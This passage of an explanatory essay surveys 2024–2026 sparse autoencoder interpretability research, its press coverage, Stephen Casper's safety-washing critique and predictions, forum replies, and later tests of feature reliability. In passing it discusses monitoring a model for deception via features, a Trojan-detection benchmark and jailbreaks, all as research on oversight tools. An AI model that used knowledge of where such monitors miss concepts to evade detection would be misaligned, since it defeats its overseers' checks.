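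The legal blog went furthest beyond the evidence. Its post, *Researchers Announce Breakthrough in AI Audit Capabilities* (2024), acknowledged that much work remained but suggested that the research might lead to "direct, feature-level regulation" and give plaintiffs new arguments about the standard of care that AI developers owe. An audit depends on negative findings, and an inactive deception feature is reassuring only if it would have been active had the model been deceiving someone. Anthropic's researchers had barely tested this property, called sensitivity, and they had mostly relied on Claude to write the descriptions of the safety features.

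The same blog warned that hackers would "undoubtedly exploit" the technique on pirated models. Axios also ended by saying that, in the wrong hands, the "dials" that make a model safer could make it more harmful. Anthropic had already answered this concern in its post, saying that its users could not adjust features and that people with a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) already had much simpler ways to remove its safeguards. Those who feared misuse and those who hoped to use the technique for auditing both took the steering demonstrations as evidence of a practical tool, although many of the demonstrations needed extreme settings.

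### OpenAI's report and Gemma Scope

OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 in June and was more guarded than Anthropic had been. In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, a post for a wider audience, the company wrote of "serious challenges" in training sparse autoencoders and said they might have to be enormous to cover most of a frontier model's concepts. It called its features "oft-interpretable patterns", and elsewhere "patterns of activity that we hope are human interpretable".

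The programmer Simon Willison repeated both phrases in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*. He also noted that two of the report's nine authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left OpenAI within the previous month. He described the result as similar to Anthropic's and pointed readers to OpenAI's interactive tool for exploring features.

News sites were less exact. Tom's Guide wrote in its headline only that OpenAI "says it's closer to cracking the mystery", but in the article it wrote that the features, according to OpenAI, reveal what the model is "thinking" about. It also called the report a first step, although Anthropic had published a similar result for Claude weeks earlier. The Decoder's headline and article differed more. The headline was *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts*, but in the article The Decoder explained only that each feature "ideally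 matches" a concept that GPT-4 uses and people can understand. A dictionary that matched the model's own concepts would show something about how GPT-4 thinks, but OpenAI had not established that its dictionary did, and its researchers had warned in the technical paper about an illusion of interpretability.

MIT Technology Review published an article on Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope on 14 November, three and a half months after the release, under the headline "Google DeepMind has a new way to look inside an AI's 'mind'". A finance blog reposted the opening as *Autoencoders are letting us peer into the black box of artificial intelligence* (2024), a title it took from the magazine's summary line. The article began with the familiar problem that nobody knows exactly how AI works. As an example, it described how people might deploy a system in a hospital or other sensitive setting without understanding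 that it had critical flaws.

The summary line was in the present tense, but the announcement had been mostly about the future. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that the field had made great progress in understanding small models. It hoped that other researchers would use Gemma Scope to extend that progress to modern models and to find real-world uses, such as dealing with hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). To catch an unknown flaw in a medical system, Gemma Scope would have to reveal something that nobody had thought to look for, which is among the hardest tasks for a sparse autoencoder.

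### Examples, baselines and outside experts

TIME, Axios, VentureBeat, GZERO and The Decoder also left out what Anthropic had omitted from its public post, such as the dead features and how its researchers chose their examples. The omission about the examples matters most. All of these outlets except TIME described the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and Axios, VentureBeat and GZERO also mentioned its neighbours, among them Alcatraz, Governor Gavin Newsom and Hitchcock's *Vertigo*. Somebody who read all four accounts might well have thought each one added evidence, but they all described the same feature, one of millions, which the researchers had picked because it was easy to interpret.

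The Decoder reported two details from the research that the other four outlets left out. Larger dictionaries split a general San Francisco feature into several narrower ones, and the researchers had applied their method only to text, even though features also responded to images. VentureBeat had reported that features responded to images of a thing as well as to its name, but not that the method had been applied only to text. This finding is some of the better evidence in the paper and deserved more attention than the model's confusion about its identity. A feature that merely tracked certain words would not be expected to respond to a photograph, so the result suggests that at least some features follow a concept across quite different kinds of input.

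None of the five outlets asked whether a simpler method could do the same job. In TIME, Perrigo wrote that for years the primary way to study the capabilities and risks of new AI systems had "simply been to chat with them", and Amodei said much the same. Any look inside a model is a great advance if the only alternative is conversation, but researchers also had linear probes, which read the activations directly. Axios likewise presented the new "dials" as an alternative to retraining a model or giving it feedback. It did not mention that Anthropic's researchers had also tried a simpler way of steering that needed neither retraining nor a dictionary.

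Journalists had little help in asking such questions, because most of the people they quoted worked at Anthropic. Perrigo interviewed Olah and Amodei. He also quoted a "summary" containing lines that are not in the public post, so Anthropic had probably given him further material, perhaps the policy memo it linked at the foot of that post. Axios, VentureBeat and The Decoder quoted only Anthropic's written words. Roose and Casey Newton interviewed Josh Batson, another Anthropic researcher, on their New York Times podcast, Hard Fork. When Perrigo returned to the subject in a short profile, *Chris Olah*, he again called the work a breakthrough and said of its limitations only that much work remained. At the foot of the profile, he disclosed that Anthropic's investors included Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, owns TIME.

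The New York Times and Wired quoted researchers from outside the company. In the Times, Roose quoted Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT, and GZERO Media reused the quotation. Andreas compared the research to the study of how people work, which has helped to cure diseases, and said that understanding models would let us "recognize when things are about to go wrong" and build better tools for controlling them. This is a good argument for wanting to understand language models, but it is not evidence that sparse autoencoders provide that understanding. GZERO still used it to support its forecast of much more control soon. Bau, in Wired, was the only outside researcher in these articles to criticize the method, and he worried about how much it would miss.

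News readers therefore did not see the objection that researchers would press hardest the following year, that nobody had shown sparse autoencoders to be better than existing tools at anything practical. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, raised it that same month in *EIS XIII*, writing that Anthropic's work had "yet to demonstrate practical usefulness over baselines", but he published it on an online forum read mostly by others in the field.

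## The charge of safety-washing and the replies, 2023 to 2024

In the same post as his remark about baselines, Casper said he suspected that Anthropic was doing interpretability research partly to look good, and he thought the publicity had already misled policymakers. His example was a sentence from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had told two governments that the black-box problem no longer existed.

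### The investors' claim that the problem was solved

The firm acknowledged that advocates of AI safety rules often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, but wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It added that this ensured the integrity of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. A commenter on *EIS XIII* with the username roha traced the passage to two documents.

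One was the firm's written evidence to a committee of the UK House of Lords. The committee opened its inquiry into large language models on 7 July 2023 and reported on 2 February 2024, according to UK Parliament's list of papers, *Large language models*. Andreessen Horowitz's submission, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, also argued that academics need open-source models because they can't afford to build their own, and that overbearing regulation could hand leadership in AI to China.

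The other was a letter to President Biden, who had just issued an executive order on AI. McNamara (2023) was already discussing the letter on 3 November 2023, in the blog post *Open Source AI*. According to roha, the signatories included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the programmer John Carmack. Press Herald also named Amjad Masad of Replit, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify.

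Both documents therefore came before Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's main sparse autoencoder result at the time was from October 2023, on a one-layer model. Nobody could then read the logic behind any commercial language model's answers. Even if somebody could, the firm's last step wouldn't have followed, because being able to inspect a model's logic does not make the model trustworthy.

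Casper wrote that Anthropic's way of presenting its work "seems to have led to" the claim. The 2023 paper came out early enough to have had this effect, and a hasty reader might have taken Anthropic's optimism about engineering at the time to mean that the hard part was over. But the firm cited no research in the sentence that made the claim, so the link to Anthropic is a guess.

According to roha, who cited a post on X, Carmack said he had not proofread the letter, and both he and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz admitted that the claim was false. Amodei later wrote in an essay that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*.

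The Lords do not seem to have believed the investors' claim about interpretability either. The House of Lords (2024) committee wrote that a British language model could be valuable "if challenges around reliability, ethics, security and interpretability can be resolved", and considered it too early to use such models in critical infrastructure or the legal system. There is good evidence that investors told lawmakers something false about interpretability, but no sign that this committee acted on it.

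### What Casper objected to

Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, had been asking for practical tests of interpretability for some time. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), a year before the post, he discussed a benchmark he had helped develop, which tests whether interpretability tools can find "Trojan horses" hidden inside neural networks. Because someone has planted the fault, a tool's answer can be checked against a known right one, which was true of hardly any of the results in Anthropic's paper.

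Stephen Casper published *EIS XIII* on 21 May 2024, the day Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out, and described the post as "a curt editorial instead of a technical piece". He called the paper "full of brilliant experiments and interesting insights", but said it had fallen short of his expectations. He wrote that he was beginning to worry that Anthropic's recent approach "might be better explained by safety washing than practical safety work".

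Safety-washing means presenting work as a contribution to safety mainly for the reputation this brings. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies advertise environmental virtues they don't have. The charge has two parts. The first is that the work does less for safety than its presentation suggests, which people can check by comparing the claims with the experiments. The second is that people did the work, or presented it as safety work, mainly for reputation, which requires evidence of their motives.

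Most of Casper's post is about the first part. He wrote that Anthropic had relied on "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". A streetlight demo is named after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Golden Gate Claude, which appeared a few days after the post, is a clear example. The researchers already had a feature for the bridge and showed that they could make the model talk about it. Someone who needs to correct a particular fault in a model has to start with the fault and look for a suitable feature, which the dictionary may not contain.

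Zack M. Davis asked in the comments whether steering wasn't already a practical task. Casper replied that the experiments were good, but that in a better one researchers would choose the changes in advance, such as the edits to a model's stored facts in a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues. They would then try to make those changes with a sparse autoencoder and compare the results with those of existing methods, such as further training, other kinds of steering or better training data.

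Casper said that Anthropic had no baseline for its edits, but Anthropic did include a small comparison with steering directions that need no dictionary. Aaron Scher, another commenter, called the comparison a "brief interlude in the appendix". It is unlikely to have satisfied Casper, because the choice of cases favoured the features.

He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computing power before anyone can make the first edit, but little for each edit after that. Training one could therefore be wasteful for a single correction but worthwhile for ten thousand, so researchers would have to decide in advance how many edits to count. He did not think this difficulty excused leaving the comparison out.

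His second objection was to broad wording, and he accused Anthropic of "Motte and Bailey claims". Somebody who argues this way makes a bold claim and, when challenged, defends a modest one that the same words could also mean. One of his examples was "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". Anthropic had shown that this is true of some features. Many readers would take it to mean that the features are interpretable in general, and the paper's only evidence for that was its comparison with neurons.

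Another of his examples fits the accusation better. Anthropic wrote that "the resulting features are highly abstract", and that they work across languages and for both text and images. The researchers had good evidence of this for some features, including the bridge feature, but they had often found others that concerned only punctuation or particular words. "The resulting features" suggests the whole dictionary, and nobody had shown that most of it fit the description.

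Casper's remaining example is the claim that Anthropic had recovered features with a single meaning from a one-layer model in 2023. This example seems weaker, given the results of that year's blind test. The claim would have been more exact if it had said how many features had a single meaning, but it is closer to what the experiment found than the other two are.

He also criticised the paper for omitting earlier research on interpretability illusions, such as a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found that a neuron can seem to stand for one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different one in another. He thought Anthropic's method was prone to the same mistake. The worry is reasonable for labels based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly, though Anthropic had also checked weaker activations for a few of the features it showcased.

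Casper wrote that peer review normally catches such problems, but that Anthropic did not take part in it. An outside reviewer could well have asked for the missing citation and a proper baseline. His last complaint was about publicity. With each new paper, he wrote, the company and its employees posted about groundbreaking progress and then added that more remained to be done. He also thought Anthropic had "orchestrated" the New York Times article that appeared the same day, though he credited the article with useful criticism.

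Despite his criticisms, Casper cited a 2024 paper by Marks and colleagues as good evidence that sparse autoencoders can be useful on tasks that researchers have not cherry-picked. Marks and colleagues had used them to reduce a known gender bias in a small model, without labelled examples that separated gender from the property the model was supposed to detect. This was a toy problem, but people debugging real systems often lack such labels too.

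### The ten predictions

On 5 May, about two weeks before the paper came out, Casper wrote down ten predictions about it. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces them with their probabilities. The last column here gives his verdict after reading the paper.

| | Experiment | Probability | In the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People look at texts that activate features and judge whether they make sense together | 99% | Yes |
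| 2 | Researchers pick readable features and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | A cherry-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Fine-tuning a model through its features, with better results than standard low-cost methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
| 5 | Showing that a model loses unforeseen harmful abilities when it has to run through the autoencoder | 20% | No |
| 6 | Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that appeared in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
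| 7 | Finding and fixing a new fault that did not appear in that data | 5% | No |
| 8 | Detecting unusual inputs by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| 9 | Training a model to behave well while researchers disturb its features | 10% | No |
| 10 | Making arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the available features | 5% | No |

He expected the first three experiments because other researchers had already done similar ones, and he said that none of the three would show that sparse autoencoders could compete with other techniques. For several of the others, he named the method that sparse autoencoders would have to compete with. To count as useful, a fix for a harmful behaviour (number 6) would have to compete with simply screening the training data, which he doubted it could do. A detector for unusual inputs (number 8) would have to beat an ordinary, non-sparse autoencoder.

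Number 5, which Casper called "passive scoping", depends on a limitation of sparse autoencoders. Suppose a model can give instructions for making a bomb, but the autoencoder was never trained on text of that kind. If the model has to work from the autoencoder's reconstruction, the reconstruction may be too poor for the model to produce the instructions. Casper noted that this, like number 4, would be useful even if nobody had interpreted anything.

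To score the paper, Casper gave it 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it did not, where p was his probability. Either way, p comes off, so the total is the number of things the paper did minus the sum of the probabilities:

score = 3 − (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

He expected 3.74 successes on average and counted three. The paper did all three of the easy things, which came first in his list and contributed 2.74 to the expected total, but none of the seven hard ones, which contributed exactly 1.

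Casper took the negative score to mean that the paper "underperformed expectations", which is true in the narrow sense that it achieved three of the ten outcomes when his probabilities implied an average of 3.74. But three was not surprisingly low. If the outcomes were independent, his probabilities gave about a 43% chance of three or fewer successes. The exact result, with the first three happening and the other seven not, had about a 25% chance and was more likely than any other combination. The outcomes probably weren't independent, because a team that decides to run comparisons with baselines may well run several, which would make it even less surprising that the paper had none.

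The score is also sensitive to one judgement. Casper counted Anthropic's work on safety-relevant features as a demonstration of a useful type of task (number 3), but not as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour (number 6), because it had not outperformed any alternative. Rejecting number 3 would have lowered the score to −1.74, and accepting number 6 would have raised it to +0.26.

The score also depends on who makes the predictions. Someone who gave the seven hard experiments no chance would have scored the same paper at +0.26 and had to conclude that it exceeded expectations. The score compares a paper with one person's predictions, so it doesn't measure the paper's quality. It is also the same whether an experiment failed, Anthropic never tried it, or Anthropic chose not to publish it.

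The list is more informative than the total. Casper had said before publication which results would count as practical usefulness, so he could not be accused of inventing a standard after seeing the paper. Anthropic published none of those results. His forecasts were very good, since everything he thought more likely than not happened and none of his other predictions did.

Users of the forecasting site Manifold later bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved to "no" in June 2025. This result adds little, because researchers could have achieved four of the seven hard ones and still fallen short of eight. The person who ran the market also said he presumed it hadn't happened, and invited others to argue otherwise.

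### The replies

In the most popular reply, Cody Rushing agreed with most of the post but thought it unfair to hold Anthropic responsible for what Andreessen Horowitz had said. He wrote that Anthropic's team had made "maybe dubious claims" about its impact on safety but had been clear that interpretability was far from solved. As evidence, he cited the doubt expressed in the paper about whether its methods were getting at the fundamental thing. He also quoted Olah, who had told the New York Times that many challenges were left but "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock".

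The quotation only partly supports Rushing. Olah said that challenges remained, so the quotation can't fairly be read as a claim that the problem was solved. But the second half of the quotation is quite a strong statement about a method that its authors were unsure how to evaluate.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was blunter than Rushing. He concluded that the investors were telling "bald faced lies to major governments", and that Anthropic's hype had not misled them. The admissions from Carmack and Casado establish that the claim was false, but not that the investors lied, since a person can sign a false statement through carelessness. Nanda and Rushing still had the stronger argument about responsibility, because a firm that wants to tell a government that a scientific problem has been solved should check with somebody who works on it.

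Casper called their points "helpful and basically fair" and said that Olah's team did a good job of noting what remained to be done. But he still argued that when the public or a government comes to believe that interpretability has been solved, people have to ask where the belief came from, and he expected that broad claims like Anthropic's contributed to it. A commenter called the gears to ascension suggested that researchers could write in anticipation of people who would misuse their words, but admitted that this was an annoying thing to ask.

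Chris Leong objected to the post for different reasons. He thought it was important to know whether the method works on large models at all, since people could have argued beforehand that it would do either better or worse on them. He added that independent researchers could run many of the missing tests but not this large-model test, because they lacked both access to a model like Claude and the computing power. He also thought some eye-catching results helped draw people into the field.

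This is a good argument for publishing the paper. It is a weaker explanation of why Anthropic left the comparisons to others, because outsiders could not run those on Claude 3 Sonnet either. They would have had to use a different model and dictionary, and anyone could always have replied to a poor result that Anthropic's dictionary was better. Leong softened his comment after reading the summary at the top of Casper's post, which he had skipped. He wrote that he was "fine" with Anthropic establishing one kind of robustness first and leaving others for later.

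Another commenter, sanxiyn, thought Leong had misread the complaint. Casper could consider the paper valuable and still be disappointed, just as a company's shares can fall after a profitable year if investors had expected more.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found the paper useful but overrated. He said that others had systematically overrated the team's work and that the team could do something about it. He thought such overrating was especially bad in a field that hopes to detect subtle and dangerous failures in AI systems, because people who are too easily impressed by their tools will miss some of those failures. He wanted researchers to build small tools that were actually useful.

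Greenblatt also doubted a more ambitious plan that he attributed to members of Anthropic's team. The plan was to list everything a model represents and check the list for signs that the model was deceiving its developers. He thought this would probably need much better technology and much more precise results. The gaps in Anthropic's dictionaries give his doubt some support, since a check for deception would be of little use if it missed most of what the model represents. His agreement with Casper was not entirely independent, as Casper's post thanked Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris for points they had made in an online discussion, though Casper had not consulted them about the post itself.

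Scher was one of the few commenters who looked at the features. He agreed that the paper lacked comparisons and added that it lacked benchmarks. For example, Anthropic could have checked whether changing the flattery features altered the model's results on existing tests of flattery.

Scher then used Anthropic's online catalogue to examine a feature for AI that threatens humanity. For such a feature to serve as an alarm, it should activate weakly only on text that is slightly related to that threat. But he found that it was only weakly active on at least one passage about machines destroying all other technology. He acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the passage, so it shows only that such cases exist. Still, it led him to doubt that anyone could set a threshold above zero without missing real cases, and he worried that the feature would not activate at all on others.

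One commenter, Jai, defended hype, arguing that it attracts criticism and so exposes flaws. That happened here, but mainly among people who read the forum.

By January 2025, researchers from both sides had co-written a review of open problems with Sharkey, including Casper, Nanda and the Anthropic researchers Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey. The review ranked fair comparisons with baselines as the highest standard for an interpretability tool, which was very close to what Casper had asked for the previous May, although co-authors of a long review need not agree with every sentence of it.

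### Casper's view in October 2024

Casper was considerably more hopeful in the next post of his series, published on 11 October 2024. He sorted interpretability research into five tiers of rigour. The lowest was untested assertion, followed by basic science and then toy or streetlight demonstrations. The fourth was for tools that do something useful at least as well as other methods, and the fifth was for tools that make AI safer on balance.

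He put Golden Gate Claude in the third tier. It impressed him, but he would rather have seen Anthropic make a model forget something. He thought researchers had barely entered the fourth tier, with a study in which strong human players learned new ideas from the chess program AlphaZero.

He also made eight predictions about the next paper on sparse autoencoders from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each prediction required a fair comparison with a suitable baseline. In May he had given Anthropic a 25% chance of finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that appeared in the autoencoder's training data. He now put the chance at 60%, though the new prediction covered three companies instead of one. The other seven predictions ranged from 10% to 20%.

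A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied that Casper should predict what would happen by a certain date rather than what a single paper would contain. The commenter said that if the team got a good result on any one of the eight things Casper had given probabilities for, it would probably publish that alone, and that it might also publish a paper on something else or one with negative results. Casper answered that his probabilities added up to 165%, so he expected the next paper to do 1.65 of the eight things on average, which did not seem crazy to him. He promised not to complain if it did only one of them really well.

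Nanda had meanwhile set up a forecasting question on whether sparse autoencoders or similar methods would beat baselines on a downstream task within a year. Forecasters put the chance at 63%. Casper found this surprisingly low, even though he had accused Anthropic of skipping such comparisons.

His suspicion of safety-washing had shifted a little. He now connected it with outsiders who had greatly overstated the progress, some of them dishonestly, and who might mislead policymakers. But he still expected safety-washing and secrecy at the large AI companies to make it hard to monitor how those companies used interpretability. He had also begun to wonder whether he should have worried less about the tools failing and more about what companies would do with them if they worked.

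### Overstatement and motive

Casper was right that Anthropic's public claims went beyond its evidence, although the company never said that it had solved interpretability. The clearest example, which Casper did not use, is the statement in Anthropic's public summary that the features were probably faithful to the model. Another example is the statement that "the resulting features are highly abstract."

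The second part of the charge has much less support. Casper gave three reasons for his suspicion: the team knew about the criticism and had not changed course, it promoted each paper in the same way, and it claimed to be motivated by real-world safety without testing its tools on real-world problems. All three would also be true of researchers who sincerely believed they had to make the method work on a large model before testing it on anything. Anthropic had said in October 2023 that this was the next obstacle, and its next major paper was about overcoming it.

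The paper's warnings also count against the idea that the researchers were out to impress, since a team that mainly wanted credit for safety had no need to write that it had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. But few people read that far into a long technical paper, and far more saw the summary, the demonstration or the news. A company can gain an unearned reputation when its publicity differs from its research, even if every researcher is sincere. Casper did not separate the researchers' motives from the company's publicity. He wondered whether the interpretability team's agenda was partly a way "to score points in social media, news, and government", although his evidence about publicity bore more directly on the company's communications.

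Anthropic stood to gain from the research and advertised it to businesses in a brochure, which is a reason to read its claims with care. Showing that the company chose its research or wording for that gain would take further evidence, such as internal discussions or a decision to avoid a test that the team expected to fail. Nobody in the thread offered such evidence, and Casper said only that he was starting to wonder.

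Leong wrote that he would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic went a year without making significant progress in evaluating how robust its approach was. Progress is easier to check than motive, though a lack of it could also mean that the evaluation was hard.

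## Whether the published features were typical, tests from 2024 to 2026

Researchers can check for cherry-picking without judging anyone's motives. Anthropic had found most of the features it displayed by searching for concepts its researchers already had in mind, so readers could not tell from them how the millions of others behaved. Readers also couldn't be sure that a displayed feature did what its label suggested, because even a page of excellent examples can mislead people about the feature. Between 2024 and 2026 several groups tested both points on open models such as Pythia, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, not on Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4.

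### When the top examples agree by accident

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), published before the sparse autoencoder boom, shows how convincing a meaningless set of examples can look. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues fed sentences to BERT, an earlier Google language model, and read the ones that activated a given neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what various songs meant. Those from Wikipedia opened with a date and described a historical event, and those from online novels described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Anyone who had looked at only one of the three collections would have labelled the neuron confidently.

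Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both saw a pattern in 14% of the sets of random sentences, 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, and 82% of the sets of top examples for directions that the researchers had picked at random. There is no reason to expect a random direction to represent anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this partly to geometry. Sentences on similar subjects have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be alike. Another collection of text occupies a different region, so different sentences lie furthest along the same direction. The researchers recommended testing every label on several collections.

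The study covers neurons and random directions in one model, so it doesn't show that sparse autoencoder features have the same fault. There is more reason to expect a meaning in a feature's direction than in a random one, because training selects directions that help to rebuild activations. Anthropic had also checked weaker activations, but only for a few of the features it displayed.

Aaron Scher's comment on *EIS XIII* described one example, for one feature, of a passage that fit the feature's description but activated it only weakly. More than a year passed before anyone measured at scale how often interpretable features fail to activate on texts they should.

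### Features that miss part of their concept

Tian and colleagues published that measurement in September 2025. They tested each feature on ten new passages that a language model had written to resemble the feature's examples. Most of the features that passed their filter did well. But of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on five or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on two or fewer.

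To check whether the language model had written poor imitations, the researchers showed annotators passages that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with real examples and with passages written for unrelated features. The annotators rated 79% of the failed passages and 83% of the real ones "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, so poor imitation does not explain most of the failures.

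Six per cent is a small share, which is fairly good news for ordinary features. But the test included only features with at least 15 activating passages in two million tokens, which excluded those that fire much less than once in 130,000 tokens. Anthropic's largest dictionary had features for many concepts far rarer than that, and those features would probably not have qualified. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of sparse autoencoder, although the companies had presented larger dictionaries as progress in 2024.

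Training itself produces some of these gaps. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is easy to check. One Gemma Scope dictionary had a feature that looked like "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short". A second feature, for the word "short" itself, was active there. Switching off this second feature affected the model's choice of first letter far more than switching off any other feature. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test after removing the "starts with S" part from the second feature's direction, which showed that the feature for "short" had absorbed the more general one.

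The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" produces their sum. A dictionary with one feature for each direction rebuilds the sum perfectly with both features at strength 1, and the penalty is 0.2 when λ is 0.1. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the sum alone at strength √2, and the penalty falls to 0.14. The reconstruction is still perfect because the word "short" always starts with S. But the lower penalty requires the "starts with S" feature to stay off for that word.

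Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a setup where one concept never appears without another, and found it in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds released by other people. Changing a dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

Absorption is a bigger problem than the splitting that gave Anthropic eleven San Francisco features. Chanin and colleagues also found splitting, with one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l, but a person who finds both features can use both. With absorption, the general feature's label looks right, but the feature has exceptions that nobody would guess from its examples.

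Researchers can find the words that a feature for "starts with S" misses by testing it on every word that starts with S. They can't list every instance of deception, so they might not notice if a general deception feature is inactive on a particular kind of fraud that has its own feature.

### Networks that had learned nothing

Even a feature with perfect specificity and sensitivity might reflect the text more than the model. Language has a lot of structure, such as recurring words, before any network processes it. A sparse autoencoder could pick up this structure from activations that encode the text, even if the model has done no interesting computation on it.

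Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average and spread as the original weights. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input token. A third version was the model before any training. In a control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the network could not recognise a repeated word.

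The test covered 100 features from each dictionary. A language model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones on which the feature was active. On the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

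People online soon compared the result to a well-known study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs, and found apparent brain activity because they had not applied a standard statistical correction. The 2024 coverage had used the language of brain scans, which made the comparison an obvious one.

Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's report on GPT-4, welcomed the scepticism but blamed the evaluation methods. He said he would bet strongly that features from random networks were "qualitatively much worse" than those from real models. Others pointed out that the control was not new. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues had trained a dictionary on a version of their one-layer model with random weights. Many of the resulting features fired on single tokens, such as "file" and "nature". Some others fired on odd subsets of code or LaTeX, and the team could find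 no sensible interpretation for them. Single-token features are the easiest to label and score, which would explain why random networks do so well on an automated test.

The evidence in the paper supports this reply. Heap and colleagues printed nine randomly sampled features from the random versions of their largest model, and the top passages for each one share a single word or fragment, such as "trainers", "lat" or "small". One fires on "Stark", in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but its automated label was people or entities that have authority over something. The three samples from the trained model are not all impressive either. One fires on the word "security", another on phrases about economic development, and the third on a jumble of code and symbols.

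Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. In the trained models, but not the random ones, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers handle more abstract concepts. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still scored well.

The salmon study discredited a careless way of using scanners, not the scanners themselves, so the comparison fits better than some of the people who used it may have intended. Heap and colleagues explicitly did not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing extra in a trained model. Their paper first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the later title emphasizes the metrics. "Anthropic already did this" is only a partial answer to the paper, because Bricken and colleagues had used one small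 model, where automated scores did separate trained from random weights. The newer result is that this separation fades as models get larger, which matters because companies were scoring features on very large models.

### Random directions in a real model

In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues reversed the experiment, keeping the language model trained and randomizing parts of the sparse autoencoder. In one baseline they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained the rest. In another they fixed the encoder at random values, so each feature responded to a random pattern in the activations and training could change only the threshold at which it fired. In a third, which they called "soft-frozen", the directions started at random values and could move only a limited distance.

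The soft-frozen version nearly matched a fully trained dictionary of the same type. On Gemma 2 2B, its average automated interpretability score was 0.88, against 0.90 for the trained one. It also did about as well in a test of editing facts, such as changing the country the model gives for Paris without changing the language it gives.

This baseline is less random than "near random" suggests, though. A feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows an angle of up to about 37 degrees. At that limit, it can still have a component of 0.6 along a direction chosen by training. That is large for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 numbers in each activation record, because two unrelated directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature can therefore learn a lot, so it isn't so surprising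 that it ends up readable.

The strictly frozen versions are the better test, and they did worse. With one type of autoencoder, they accounted for about 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% after normal training. With another type, random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, while trained ones scored 0.72 to 0.74. Training clearly helps, but about 30% of the features with a random encoder still had interpretability scores above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. A researcher could have filled a page with readable examples from those features alone. Korznikov and colleagues described their findings as a critique of how the field evaluates sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

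### Training the same dictionary twice

Training starts from random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. If a model has one true set of features and a sparse autoencoder finds it, the seed should make no difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximize overall similarity, first comparing encoder weights and then decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both comparisons gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

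By this standard, 42% of the features were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The shared fraction rose only slowly with more runs. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Features found in many runs had higher interpretability scores on average, but some unshared features were also interpretable. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The closest feature in the other run was a vaguely labelled one for characters inside longer words. A feature for adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes" appeared in both runs almost unchanged.

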